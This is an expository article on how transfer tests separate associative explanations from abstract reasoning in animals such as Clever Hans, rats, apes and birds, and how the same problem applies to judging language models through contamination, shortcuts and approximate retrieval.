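# Transfer tests and associative explanations of apparent reasoning in animals and language models

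## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

A transfer test is an experiment that gives an animal, a person or a machine a changed version of a task it has already mastered. The experimenter changes either the task's appearance or its underlying structure and keeps the other the same. Psychologists use such tests when success on the original task has more than one possible explanation and does not show which is correct. A crow that avoids a trap may represent how the trap works, or it may have learned that one part of the apparatus usually goes with food. A language model (a computer program trained on a large amount of text to produce text) may solve an analogy by working out the relation between the terms or by reproducing the answer to a similar analogy in its training text.

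The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions about arithmetic, reading, the calendar and music by tapping a hoof. Either he worked out the answers, or something around him signalled when to stop. In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst reported how he separated these explanations, first by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. When nobody present could see the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the number, he was right in 98% of 42. For sums, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answers.

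Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the difference. Hans was responding to the questioner's head movements. He started tapping when the questioner bent forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up very slightly at the right tap. Later retellings often place the cue in the questioner's face, but Pfungst found that a questioner could stop the horse even with his back turned.

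In Pfungst's most telling test, the two explanations predicted different numbers. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap. Hans tapped 14 times. Distress might explain why a horse that can count fails in blinders, but it would not make the horse stop exactly when the questioner moved.

### Learning by association

Hans had learned a link between a movement and the moment to stop. In associative learning, links between cues, actions and outcomes strengthen or weaken with experience of which events follow which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes its two common forms. In classical conditioning, one event comes to signal another. For example, a dog that repeatedly hears a bell before food begins to salivate at the bell. In instrumental conditioning (also called operant conditioning), the consequences of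 an action change how often the animal performs it. A cat in a puzzle box tries many actions until one happens to open the door, and over repeated trials it performs that action sooner. The psychologist Edward Thorndike called this strengthening and weakening of actions by their results the law of effect. Hans's skill was plausibly instrumental, because stopping at the head jerk earned a reward and stopping at other moments did not.

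Animals also apply learned associations to new stimuli that look like old ones, which is called stimulus generalisation. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* gives the example of a bird that will eat a cherry without having tasted that particular cherry. In *Digital embryos*, eight pigeons learned to sort artificial shapes into two classes, and then chose correctly on about 91% of trials with new members of the classes, against about 92% with the trained ones. They could not learn the answers for the new shapes during the test, because reward on those trials did not depend on their choice. High scores on new items are therefore compatible with learning by resemblance.

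The most influential formal account of association is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. *How common is a common error term?* gives it in this form:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

- V is the associative strength of a cue, roughly how strongly the animal expects the outcome when the cue appears, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial.
- α is a learning rate for the cue. A loud noise has a higher α than a faint one.
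- β is a learning rate for the outcome.
- λ is the most associative strength that the outcome can support. It is zero on a trial without the outcome.
- ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present on the trial.

The quantity in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happens and what the animal expects. The animal learns more when this error is larger, and learns nothing from a fully expected outcome. An earlier equation had treated each cue separately. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains that Rescorla and Wagner's decisive step was to calculate the error once per trial from all the cues together, so cues that appear together compete.

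As an example of the competition, suppose λ is 100 and αβ is 0.5 for both a noise and a light. A rat hears the noise before a shock on the first four trials. On the fifth and sixth, the light comes on with the noise.

| Trial | Cues | ΣV before | Error | Change per cue | V of noise after | V of light after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | Noise | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 0 |
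| 3 | Noise | 75 | 25 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Noise | 87.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 93.75 | 0 |
| 5 | Noise and light | 93.75 | 6.25 | 3.125 | 96.875 | 3.125 |
| 6 | Noise and light | 100 | 0 | 0 | 96.875 | 3.125 |

The light ends with a strength of about 3, and further pairings add nothing. If the rat had met both cues together from the start, each would have gained 50 on the first trial. The light precedes the same shock in both cases, but the earlier training with the noise blocks learning about the light.

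Kamin (1967) had reported this blocking effect in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* before the rule existed. His rats pressed a bar for food while a three-minute signal occasionally ended in a shock. He measured their fear of the signal by how much it suppressed pressing, with a ratio of .50 for no effect and .00 for complete suppression. Rats that had eight trials with noise and light together later had a ratio of .05 when tested with the light alone. Rats that had sixteen trials with the noise alone before the same eight trials had a ratio of .45, about the same as rats trained only with the noise (.44). In 106 of 153 rats, suppression weakened when the light was first added to the noise, which suggests that they noticed the light but learned nothing from it because the shock was no surprise. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an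 Insect* mentions researchers who had trouble replicating the effect in rats.

Blocking resembles a judgement about causes. A person who already knew that the noise predicted the shock might also conclude that the light was irrelevant. The Rescorla–Wagner rule produces the same result by subtraction, so an associative explanation of a success can be much subtler than "the animal repeats whatever was rewarded".

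### Pulling two cues apart

Suppose a bird faces two rods, each next to a tray of food. The red rod hooks onto its tray, so pulling it brings the food closer. The blue rod stops short of its tray, and pulling it does nothing. The experimenter swaps the rods' positions at random, and after fifty trials the bird pulls the red one nearly every time. Colour and causal structure have both predicted the reward on every trial, so fifty more correct choices would not help show which one the bird uses.

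For the transfer test, the experimenter hooks the blue rod to its tray and leaves the red one short of its tray. A bird that has learned to choose by colour will pull red, while one that has learned that a rod must hold the tray to move it will pull blue. This is a conflict item, a test item on which the surface cue and the abstract rule lead to different answers. Pfungst's fourteen taps worked in the same way.

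A bird that chooses blue may have learned what a hook touching a tray looks like without understanding why the contact matters. The experimenter can test this by joining the rod and tray with a wire loop or a magnet, which keeps them connected but changes how the connection looks. If the bird chooses red, the order of training could explain the mistake. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that if the bird learned the colour before it ever saw the hook, colour would block learning about the connection.

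Real experiments follow the same logic. In *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Counting Ability*, the monkeys had to respond to the sixth pattern in a series, and in the transfer test the patterns varied randomly in size, colour and shape. The gaps between them also varied, from half a second to a second and a half, so elapsed time was an unreliable guide, though still of some use because a sixth pattern tends to come later than a fifth. Sometimes transfer tests show that an animal has learned something much narrower than its training scores suggested. In *Same/Different Abstract Concept Learning by Archerfish (Toxotes chatareus)*, one fish completed training to tell "same" pairs of shapes from "different" ones, then failed when six new shapes replaced the original six. The experimenters suspected that the small training set had affected the rule the fish learned, so they trained it again with sixty shapes.

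When performance is measured matters as much as which items are tested. First-trial performance is the choice an animal makes on a new task before any feedback from that task. In the worked example above, a single trial brought the noise to half its maximum associative strength. An animal can learn that fast during a transfer test too, so an average over twenty test trials may mix what it brought to the test with what it learned during the test. Kamin reported only the first test trial for his rats, although he noted that including later trials would not have changed his conclusions.

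*Prior associations affect bumblebees' generalization performance in a tool-selection task* used a similarly strict score. The bees had learned to roll a ball to a central hole. In the single test bout, the platform had a colour they had not met in training, and three balls of different colours lay around it. A bee failed if it rolled a ball that did not match the platform, even though it could keep trying. This score yields only one informative choice per bee, and a bee that picks at random will be right one time in three, so the experimenter needs many bees.

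Success on the first trial rules out learning during the test, but not stimulus generalisation from training. The pigeons that sorted artificial shapes would also have scored well on the first trial. A convincing test needs a first choice on an item that does not resemble the trained ones in any way that favours the right answer.

### Lean and rich explanations

Psychologists call an explanation lean if it accounts for a success by association, innate bias or surface cues, without abstract reasoning. In a rich explanation, the animal represents causes, relations or rules that hold when appearances change. The same contrast appears in research on children. For example, an infant might expect a woman to search for a toy where she left it, even though someone has since moved it. A rich explanation is that the infant represents her false belief. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*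 describes a lean one, that the infant has learned that people look for objects where they last saw them. Both explanations predict that the infant will expect the woman to search in the original place.

Mistakes can be just as ambiguous. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* concerns children who pass tests about false beliefs but fail apparently easier ones about true beliefs. A lean theorist can take these errors as evidence that the children never understood belief and used a rule about who saw what. A rich theorist can answer that the children do understand belief, but the odd wording or setting of the question misleads them.

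Animal researchers have long had a rule for such cases, known as Morgan's Canon. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan held that nobody should credit an action to a higher mental process if a process lower in the scale of evolution and development can fairly account for it. The rule puts the burden of proof on the explanation that invokes the higher process. Morgan reasoned that higher faculties evolve out of lower ones, so an animal may have the lower without the higher, and the investigator needs evidence before assuming both. He did not argue that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, and he thought human-like reasoning was often the simpler explanation, just as a sudden crack in the earth is a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than long erosion by a river.

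Morgan also allowed explaining an act by a higher process if independent evidence already shows that the animal has that process. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most readers today still treat the Canon as a principle of parsimony, a reading that many philosophers dispute. The Canon applies only when the evidence fits both a higher and a lower process, and a transfer test is meant to produce evidence that fits only one of them.

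### Why the same doubt arises for language models

In the first stage of training a language model, developers collect an enormous body of text, and a program splits it into tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a common number. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over a vast number of tokens. As with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the size of each correction depends on how wrong the prediction was.

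To turn this text predictor into a model that answers questions, developers train it further on examples of good answers, then reward answers that people or other programs rate highly. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward solutions that pass an automatic check. This resembles instrumental conditioning in that rewarded outputs become more likely. A correct output does not guarantee, at any stage, that the model reached it by the reasoning a person would use.

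In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay on her 2025 lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Melanie Mitchell lists several reasons why a test score may overstate a model's ability. One is contamination, which occurs when the training data include test items or close variants of them. A model that has seen a puzzle with its solution can give the answer without solving the puzzle. Another is the shortcut, a surface pattern that leads to right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, if the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually correct, a model can score well by choosing the longest option, just as Hans could answer correctly by responding to the head jerk that cued him.

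Mitchell also uses the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for cases where a model was not trained on the exact question but can fill in the answer from many similar questions and answers in its training data. A word problem about trains, for example, may differ from a thousand solved problems only in its names and numbers. Approximate retrieval is the counterpart of stimulus generalisation. It is harder to rule out than contamination because searching the training data for the test's exact wording will not find it.

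Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, use Clever Hans to warn against overestimating AI systems. They warn equally against underestimating them, because a test designed for humans may hide an ability that a very different system has.

It is usually harder to tell whether a test is new to a language model than whether it is new to a bee or a pigeon. An experimenter can keep a laboratory animal away from a particular colour until the day of the test, and can then be fairly sure that the animal has not seen it before. The training text of a large model is too big for anyone to read, and outsiders often cannot even search it. Even if a puzzle's inventor has shown it to nobody, that text may contain hundreds of similar puzzles with their solutions.

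## The lean view: association explains the success

In 1898 Edward Thorndike published the puzzle-box experiments behind his law of effect, with curves showing how long each cat took to escape on successive trials. He reasoned that if a cat came to understand the latch, its escape times would drop suddenly and stay low. Most of the curves fell gradually and unevenly, so he concluded that the cats had learned by association. He also distrusted the stories of clever animals common in books of his day, because people reported the dog that found its way home from Brooklyn to Yonkers but not the hundreds that got lost.

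The psychologist Sara Shettleworth restated the case in 2010 as a defence of "killjoy" explanations. In a passage reprinted in Improbable Research's *Consternation about cleverness of humans & others* (2013), she observes that impressive complexity often arises from simple processes in biology, as in insect societies, but that students of animal minds tend to find this disappointing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks crows' apparent insight may come from their natural repertoire or from cues in their surroundings, and chimpanzees' apparent mind-reading from learned and innate rules about social situations. She applies the argument to people too, since simple and unconscious processes drive much human behaviour.

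Heyes (2011), in *Simple minds*, defends association more cautiously, as an explanation that researchers must test but should never accept by default. It deserves testing because associative learning is so widespread. Experimenters have found blocking in honeybees and garden snails, and brain imaging suggests that people use prediction errors to decide how far to trust an adviser.

Her main example is an experiment in which six female chimpanzees chose between coloured tokens. One colour earned a slice of banana for the chooser alone, and the other earned a slice each for her and a partner in the next cage. The chimpanzees favoured the generous colour, except when the next cage was empty. The experimenters concluded that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others. Heyes noticed that the banana came in paper that rustled loudly. Because the rustle always preceded the taste of banana,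 it could have become pleasant in itself, and the generous token produced it twice. When the next cage was empty, there was no second rustle, so her explanation also fits the result of that control.

She proposed playing the rustle from next door while the chooser can see that the partner gets nothing. The preference should persist if the sound drives the choice, but vanish if concern for the partner does. Choosers motivated by concern might also favour relatives and friends. The original experimenters looked for such a difference and found none, although their measure may have been too coarse to detect it.

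### How value passes backward along a chain

The rustling paper is an example of conditioned reinforcement, in which an event that precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself. Dog trainers use the same process when they pair a click with food and then reward the dog with clicks. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, built a model of it with two learning rules:

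Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

- v is the value of performing a given action in the present situation.
- w is the learned value of the present situation itself.
- u′ is the inborn value of the situation that comes next. It is high for food.
- w′ is the learned value of the situation that comes next.
- α is a learning rate, which may differ between the two rules.

Without w′, the first rule is the Rescorla–Wagner rule applied to actions and can strengthen only the action that directly produces food. Adding w′ lets the rule also strengthen an action that leads to a situation that has become valuable.

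Suppose an ape must pick up a tool, carry it to a box and insert it to get food worth 100. Both learning rates are 0.5, effort carries no penalty and the ape performs the whole sequence correctly each time. The table gives the learned value of each situation after each run.

| Run | Sees the tool | Holds the tool | At the box with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
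| 3 | 12.5 | 50 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 31.25 | 68.75 | 93.75 |
| 5 | 50 | 81.25 | 96.875 |

The box gains value first, then the tool in the hand, then the sight of the tool. In this error-free example, the value of the correct action in each situation grows by the same amounts. By the third run, picking up the tool has gained value although the food is still two actions away. The ape never needs to represent the food while it reaches for the tool.

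A third rule turns values into choices. The probability of taking an action with value v is proportional to e^(βv), so the animal usually takes the most valuable action and sometimes tries another. The larger β is, the more often it takes the most valuable action.

The difficulty is finding the reward in the first place. An animal with ten possible actions at each of four steps would need about 10,000 attempts if every mistake sent it back to the start. Young chimpanzees learning to crack nuts with stones face about 100 million possible sequences, but Enquist and colleagues point out that they have help. Most mistakes have minor consequences, and now and then a youngster steals an opened nut from its mother, so it learns to value opened nuts before it can crack one. With such conditions built in, the simulated chimpanzee became proficient after about 1,500 attempts. This kind of help also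 matters in real animals. Black rats failed for three months to learn to strip pine cones unless the experimenters gave them partly opened cones.

The simulation is also relevant to Thorndike's curves, because it shows why sudden improvement is weak evidence of reasoning. Successful nut-cracking appeared over about 100 attempts, which an observer might take for insight, but the underlying values had been growing all along.

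Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, applied the model to experiments that other researchers had taken as evidence of planning in apes and ravens. The ravens first learned that a stone would release food from a box and that a person would exchange a bottle cap for food. They then chose between the useful object and several useless ones, and could use their choice only after a delay of 15 minutes or 17 hours. In some tests they could take a small piece of food immediately instead. Lind's simulated ravens, like the real ones, mostly chose the useful object, even over the small reward, because training had made the stone and the cap valuable. When he removed w′ from the model, the simulated ravens took the small reward.

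Lind used the same learning settings throughout, so he did not tune the model to each result. The model underestimated the real ravens' success with the stone. It fitted worst in an experiment where apes received food for bringing back the right tool without having to use it. They brought it on 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the simulation predicted. Lind noted that a larger penalty for the action would narrow the gap, but that would mean adjusting the model after seeing the result. The simulations show only that association could have produced most of the behaviour. The animals had also earned food for correct choices during most of the tests.

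### Categories without hidden causes

Daniel Povinelli, Jennifer Vonk, Derek Penn and Keith Holyoak deny that animals reason about hidden causes, and readers often mistake them for associationists. According to Vonk and Povinelli's 2006 unobservability hypothesis, chimpanzees have abstract categories of things they can perceive, including patterns in others' behaviour, but lack concepts of things that nobody can perceive, such as forces and beliefs. A chimpanzee may learn that unsupported objects fall, and apply this to objects it has never seen, without representing anything that pulls them down.

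In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli proposed the relational reinterpretation hypothesis, which holds that many animals detect perceptual relations, such as the sameness of two shapes, but only humans reinterpret these as instances of higher-order relations. For example, the pairs AA and BB share no letters, but both consist of identical items. An animal that matches AA with BB rather than with CD seems to compare one relation with another. Penn and his colleagues argued that it could instead be comparing how much variety each pair contains.

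Neither hypothesis is plain associationism. In a 2007 review of causal learning, Penn and Povinelli concluded that the animal evidence fits neither traditional associative theories nor the inferential theories that oppose them. Their position is also compatible with test results that would rule out a simpler one. The bird with the coloured rods could ignore colour and choose correctly with every new material, yet represent only the visible contact between rod and tray.

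### The logical problem and the goggles test

When applied to mind-reading, this position leads to what philosophers call the logical problem. Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee avoids food after a dominant one has watched someone hide it. The low-ranking chimpanzee may infer from the direction of the dominant's gaze that he saw the food, and therefore predict that he will take it. Or it may predict this directly from the direction of his gaze, without inferring that he saw anything. Any animal that reads minds must start from observable behaviour, so a rule about behaviour can always produce the same prediction without the mental step.

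Experimenters can exclude such rules one at a time. One proposed rule was that chimpanzees avoid any food a dominant has looked at. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a test in which a chimpanzee and a competitor took turns choosing from three buckets. Both had watched food go into one bucket, and only the chimpanzee had watched food go into another. When the competitor had already chosen, the food in the bucket they both knew about was probably gone, and the chimpanzee avoided that bucket. A defender of behaviour rules can still suggest another rule, such as "competitors take food from where they saw it hidden".

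The goggles test, which Heyes proposed in the 1990s, is designed to rule out the whole family of rules. The animal learns from its own experience whether it can see through a new object, and then watches someone else use one that looks the same. Because it has never seen how others behave with the object, it has no rule about their behavior to apply. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues ran a version with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, reported in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*. Each ape spent a few minutes in front of a cloth barrier that was either opaque or transparent at close range. The two kinds of barrier looked identical from a distance.

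All the apes then watched the same video. An actor saw an object go into one of two boxes and stepped behind the barrier. While he was there, an ape-like character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The actor came back and reached between the boxes for six seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked. An ape that thought the actor had seen nothing from behind the barrier should expect him to search the first box.

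Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier looked at that box for longer than expected by chance, and those that had experienced the transparent one did not. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but it came from 30 apes, and the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. Heyes had argued that in a similar study of infants, a see-through blindfold might have distracted them less than an opaque one, leaving them freer to follow the object. Kano and colleagues checked for this in the apes and found that both groups had paid equal attention to the object's movements.

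Results from earlier goggles tests were mixed. Chimpanzees did not preferentially beg from a person whose mask they knew to be transparent. However, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) found in *The goggles experiment* that chimpanzees competing for food took their own experience of a screen into account. The philosopher Robert Lurz has argued that even a clear pass would be compatible with a lean explanation. An ape could learn that an opaque barrier blocks the line between eyes and object, and apply this to the actor without any concept of seeing. His explanation is much richer than a learned link between a person's gaze and that person's next move.

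### Is the lean explanation simpler?

When an associative and a cognitive explanation fit the evidence equally well, many researchers think the associative one should be preferred. Buckner writes in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’* that the field's standard method accepts a cognitive explanation only after ruling out the associative ones. Researchers usually justify this preference with Morgan's Canon, and Heyes reviews two philosophers' reasons for thinking that the Canon cannot justify it.

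Elliott Sober found a gap in Morgan's argument. Morgan allowed that each mental faculty could grow or shrink independently as species evolve. A species could then have a higher faculty without a lower one, so the lower is not automatically the safer guess. Simon Fitzpatrick objected that simplicity comes in several kinds, which often conflict. An explanation can posit fewer kinds of process, fewer evolutionary changes, fewer repetitions of a process or a smaller load on memory. The chained model needs only a few short rules, but it also needs 1,500 attempts at a nut and a stored value for every situation and action. Sober has also shown that an explanation involving beliefs about beliefs can have fewer adjustable parameters than one involving beliefs alone.

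Evolutionary arguments do not settle the matter either. Large brains use a lot of energy, so we might expect elaborate reasoning to be rare. But chimpanzees have large brains and a close relative that reasons, so in their case evolutionary considerations favor reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Irina Mikhalevich's concern about the argument that association is everywhere. If researchers choose association whenever the evidence fits both explanations equally well, association will look more common than it is, and they cannot then use its apparent commonness to justify choosing it.

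Povinelli and Vonk argue more specifically that a mind-reader must know which behaviour goes with which mental state, so it needs all the behaviour-reader's knowledge plus mental concepts. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call answer that the single concept of seeing covers many experiments, while the behaviour-reader needs a separate rule for each. The lean explanation therefore has fewer kinds of representation than the rich one but more rules, and nobody has shown which count matters more.

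### Can it fail?

Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers make the more damaging charge that behaviour rules "predict" results only after the results are known. The charge is fair when someone invents a rule for one experiment and never tests it again. The rustling-paper explanation was also proposed after the results were known, but it made a new prediction that could turn out false.

Formal models are easier to refute, especially when they predict mistakes. In 1980 the psychologist Patricia Cronin let pigeons peck a red or a green light, and only red led to food, a minute later. For one group, pecking red turned on a yellow light, then a blue one, then food came. Pecking green turned on blue, then yellow, then nothing. In the chained model, blue should become rewarding because it comes just before food, so pigeons should peck green, which turns on blue at once. They chose green about 90% of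 the time and missed the food. Enquist and colleagues reproduced this result with the model long after the experiment, so they did not forecast it, but an animal that understood the consequences of its pecks would have chosen red.

*Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) gives a current statement of the lean view and applies a similar test to rule learning. Zebra finches had learned to respond to the sound sequences ABA and BAB, and to ignore AAB, ABB, BAA and BBA. If they had learned that the first and last sounds must match, they should have responded to ABBA. They mostly ignored it and responded to ABAB, whose first and last sounds differ. Lind and Jon-And attribute this to fading memory traces, in which the latest sounds weigh most. ABBA ends in BBA, which the birds had learned to ignore, and ABAB ends in BAB, which they had been rewarded for responding to.

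A rule against immediate repeats would fit these choices equally well. The experimenters therefore retrained the birds on sequences that such a rule could not sort, and only two birds learned the task. The trace model predicts this difficulty, because sequences such as ABBA and BBA leave nearly the same traces but now required opposite responses. If birds reliably applied a pattern to entirely new sounds without reward during the test, that would be strong evidence against the model. Lind and Jon-And consider the existing reports of this inconclusive. They also cite associative reanalyses of other well-known results, including the water-displacement experiments. *Social learning through associative processes* extends the chained model to learning from others.

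Defenders of the lean view, accused of explaining results after the fact, can reply that supporters of mind-reading do the same. When chimpanzees fail one goggles test and pass another, for example, those supporters say that competition motivates the animals better, which may be true.

### Approximate retrieval in language models

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes how language models work in general as approximate retrieval. He wrote in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that a database returns a stored record exactly, while a model's answer may match no document in its training text. He considers models useful for proposing plans, provided that a separate program checks the plans.

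An older argument is that a system can't learn meaning from words alone. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns which messages tend to follow which. It can impersonate one of them in small talk. But when the other is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has encountered only words and never the things they refer to. A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. They were criticizing models trained only to predict text. The leading systems now also learn from images and from rewarded answers, so that description no longer fits them. Bender still defends the conclusion, most recently in *The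 AI Con*, her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

Kambhampati has extended his thesis to models that write out long working before they answer. In 2025 he and his colleagues argued that rewarding checked solutions during training turns the results of trial and error into patterns that a model can later retrieve. They also warned against treating the written working as a record of reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, from the same year, his group trained small models on mazes with step-by-step working. Models trained on working unrelated to the maze did about as well as those trained on correct working. Working can therefore improve answers without being valid reasoning, at least in small models built for one task.

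Like the invented behaviour rule, the thesis risks fitting any result. When a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, it cannot have retrieved the solution. A defender can say that it combined familiar techniques, but so do human mathematicians. No success could count against the thesis unless the defender states in advance how far a problem must be from the training text for retrieval to fail. Kambhampati does make one testable prediction. If models depend on familiar wording, renaming the objects in a planning problem should lower their scores even though the logic stays the same.

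## The rich view: some successes need abstract knowledge

Lean theorists warn against crediting animals with abilities they lack. The primatologist Frans de Waal thought it was just as serious a mistake to refuse to recognise abilities that other animals share with us, which he called "anthropodenial" in 1999. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he agreed that researchers should be reluctant to propose a capacity without evidence for it in a species' behaviour. But he saw no good reason to avoid a concept merely because it came from studying people. A critic who objects to a human-like explanation has to show what is wrong with it in that particular case.

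The encyclopedia makes a related point about calling association the "null hypothesis", as if it should be accepted until someone disproves it. Experimenters can treat a statistical null hypothesis this way because they can calculate how much their results would vary by chance alone, but they have no such calculation for association.

These arguments are reasons to consider rich explanations, but they do not show that any of them is true. Much of the evidence comes from Josep Call, Amanda Seed and their colleagues, who compared how apes learn about causes with how they learn about arbitrary signals.

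### Perceptual, structural and symbolic knowledge

*Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) uses Seed and Call's earlier distinction between three kinds of knowledge. Suppose an animal must slide food through a box without the food getting caught in a trap. It could learn to do this in three ways, each of which would lead to different successes and mistakes.

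| Kind of knowledge | What the animal takes the trap to be | Changes that should not matter | Changes that should cause trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | A horizontal line | Making the line too flimsy to stop food | Giving the trap a new look |
| Structural | A solid barrier | New colours or textures, or having to feel for the barrier in the dark | Keeping the look but removing the barrier's effect |
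| Symbolic | A mark that stands for a barrier | Replacing the mark with one that looks nothing like it, once its meaning is clear | Making the mark so interesting as an object that its meaning is overlooked |

Structural knowledge is abstract in that it is not tied to one appearance or one sense, but it still concerns physical properties such as solidity and weight. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) had recognised only two levels, perceptual relations and the higher-order relations they attributed only to humans. Seed and colleagues object that this puts "solid things cannot pass through barriers" and "food is near the red shape" together in the lower level, although they are very different kinds of knowledge. They accept that symbolic knowledge may be uniquely human, so the dispute is about structural knowledge, the middle level.

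They also doubt that the important boundary is between humans and all other animals. In experiments from the 1980s, pigeons and birds of the crow family learned equally quickly to make one response when two stimuli matched and another when they differed, but only the birds of the crow family applied the rule to new stimuli.

### Causal cues against arbitrary ones

To test for structural knowledge, experimenters give an animal two versions of a task. In both, a cue predicts the reward perfectly, and the two cues look as similar as possible. The cue is physically connected to the reward in the causal version but not in the arbitrary one. If the animal only learns which cue goes with food, it should learn both versions at about the same rate. Experimenters have also used arbitrary cues as controls in the water-tube experiments.

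Call argues that apes learn causal relations readily and arbitrary ones poorly. In *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes* (2004), he tested 30 apes with two cups, one of which contained food. The apes chose correctly when he shook the full cup and it rattled. As a group, they also chose correctly when he shook only the empty cup, which made no noise, so they picked a cup they had neither seen into nor heard. Control tests showed that they were not simply drawn to noisy cups and had not learned the cue during the study. Call concluded that they understood that food causes the rattle. The individual results were weaker, as only nine apes scored above chance with both sight and sound.

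In another experiment, chimpanzees saw a balance beam with a cup at each end. When hidden food tipped the beam, they chose the lower cup. They showed no such preference when the cups sat on a fixed slope, or when the experimenter pushed one end of a level beam down by hand. Seed and colleagues stress that the beam moved identically in the food and hand conditions. However, a hand on the beam could also distract a chimpanzee or signal something to it, so the two conditions were not perfectly matched.

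In *Chimpanzee problem-solving*, Hanus and Call (2011) had eight chimpanzees search for juice among five opaque bottles that were hard to open. In the causal version, the juice bottle was heavy and the others were empty. In the arbitrary version, all five weighed the same and the juice bottle had a different colour. A chimpanzee choosing at random would open three bottles on average to find the juice. With the weight cue, the average fell from 2.4 bottles in the first five trials to 1.2 in the last five. With the colour cue, it stayed close to three.

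Weight might be easier to notice than colour. Hanus and Call tested this by asking seven other chimpanzees to hand over bottles in exchange for juice, so that weight no longer indicated what was inside. The chimpanzees learned to use neither weight nor colour in 40 trials. This shows that weight is not always a powerful cue, but their failure to learn either cue doesn't show that both are equally easy to learn. Better evidence comes from an earlier study in which apes learned arbitrary cues, and learned colour at least as fast as weight.

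### The covered strings

The closest visual match between causal and arbitrary cues comes from an experiment with six chimpanzees and six bonobos. Each ape chose between two strings, each with food tied to the far end. One string was whole and the other had a five-centimetre gap, so pulling the broken one did not bring the food. In the transparent version, the ape could see all of both strings.

In the covered version, a lid hid the middle of the strings but left the food and the near ends visible. The experimenters stuck one whole string and one with a matching gap on the lid, directly above the real strings. An ape could therefore succeed by the same visual rule as before, pulling on the side without a gap.

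Five chimpanzees and three bonobos solved the transparent version, but none of the twelve apes solved the covered version in 100 trials. Half of the apes had started with the transparent version, and even those that had solved it did not use the gap on the lid. Seed and colleagues conclude that the successful apes had not merely linked the look of a gap with the absence of food.

*Abstract Knowledge in the Broken-String Problem* (Mayer, Call and colleagues, 2014) reports the full study, with capuchin monkeys added, and gives the limit as 120 trials. To pass, an animal needed 11 correct choices out of 12 on the first day or at least 19 out of 24 later. Six of eight capuchins solved the uncovered version, and none solved the covered one. Chimpanzees took an average of 64 trials to pass the uncovered version, and bonobos took 75. If the apes had structural knowledge, it made learning possible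 but did not give most of them the answer at once.

Twelve children in each age group also took part, with up to 48 trials on each version. The experimenters told them little more than to try to get a sticker.

| Age | Solved the uncovered version | Solved the covered version |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 3½ | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 5½ | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| 6½ | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

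The 3½-year-olds performed much like the apes. Among the 5½-year-olds, only one of the six who began with the covered version solved it, compared with five of the six who had done the uncovered version first. Mayer and colleagues suggest that older children treat the strings on the lid as a picture of the strings below. They argue that experience with real strings would not help a child who was only learning an arbitrary pattern. But stimulus generalisation also predicts that this experience would help, because the two gaps look alike. A lean theorist would find it harder to explain why the apes did not generalise in the same way.

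### Does the difference require structural knowledge?

The lid also hid the string's movement, so the apes received less feedback from each pull. Mayer and colleagues tested this by showing six new chimpanzees the real strings for two or three seconds and then hiding the middle under a plain lid. All three chimpanzees that did the uncovered version first passed, but only one of the three that started with the lid did. The results were similar for twelve 3½-year-old children, with six of six and one of six passing.

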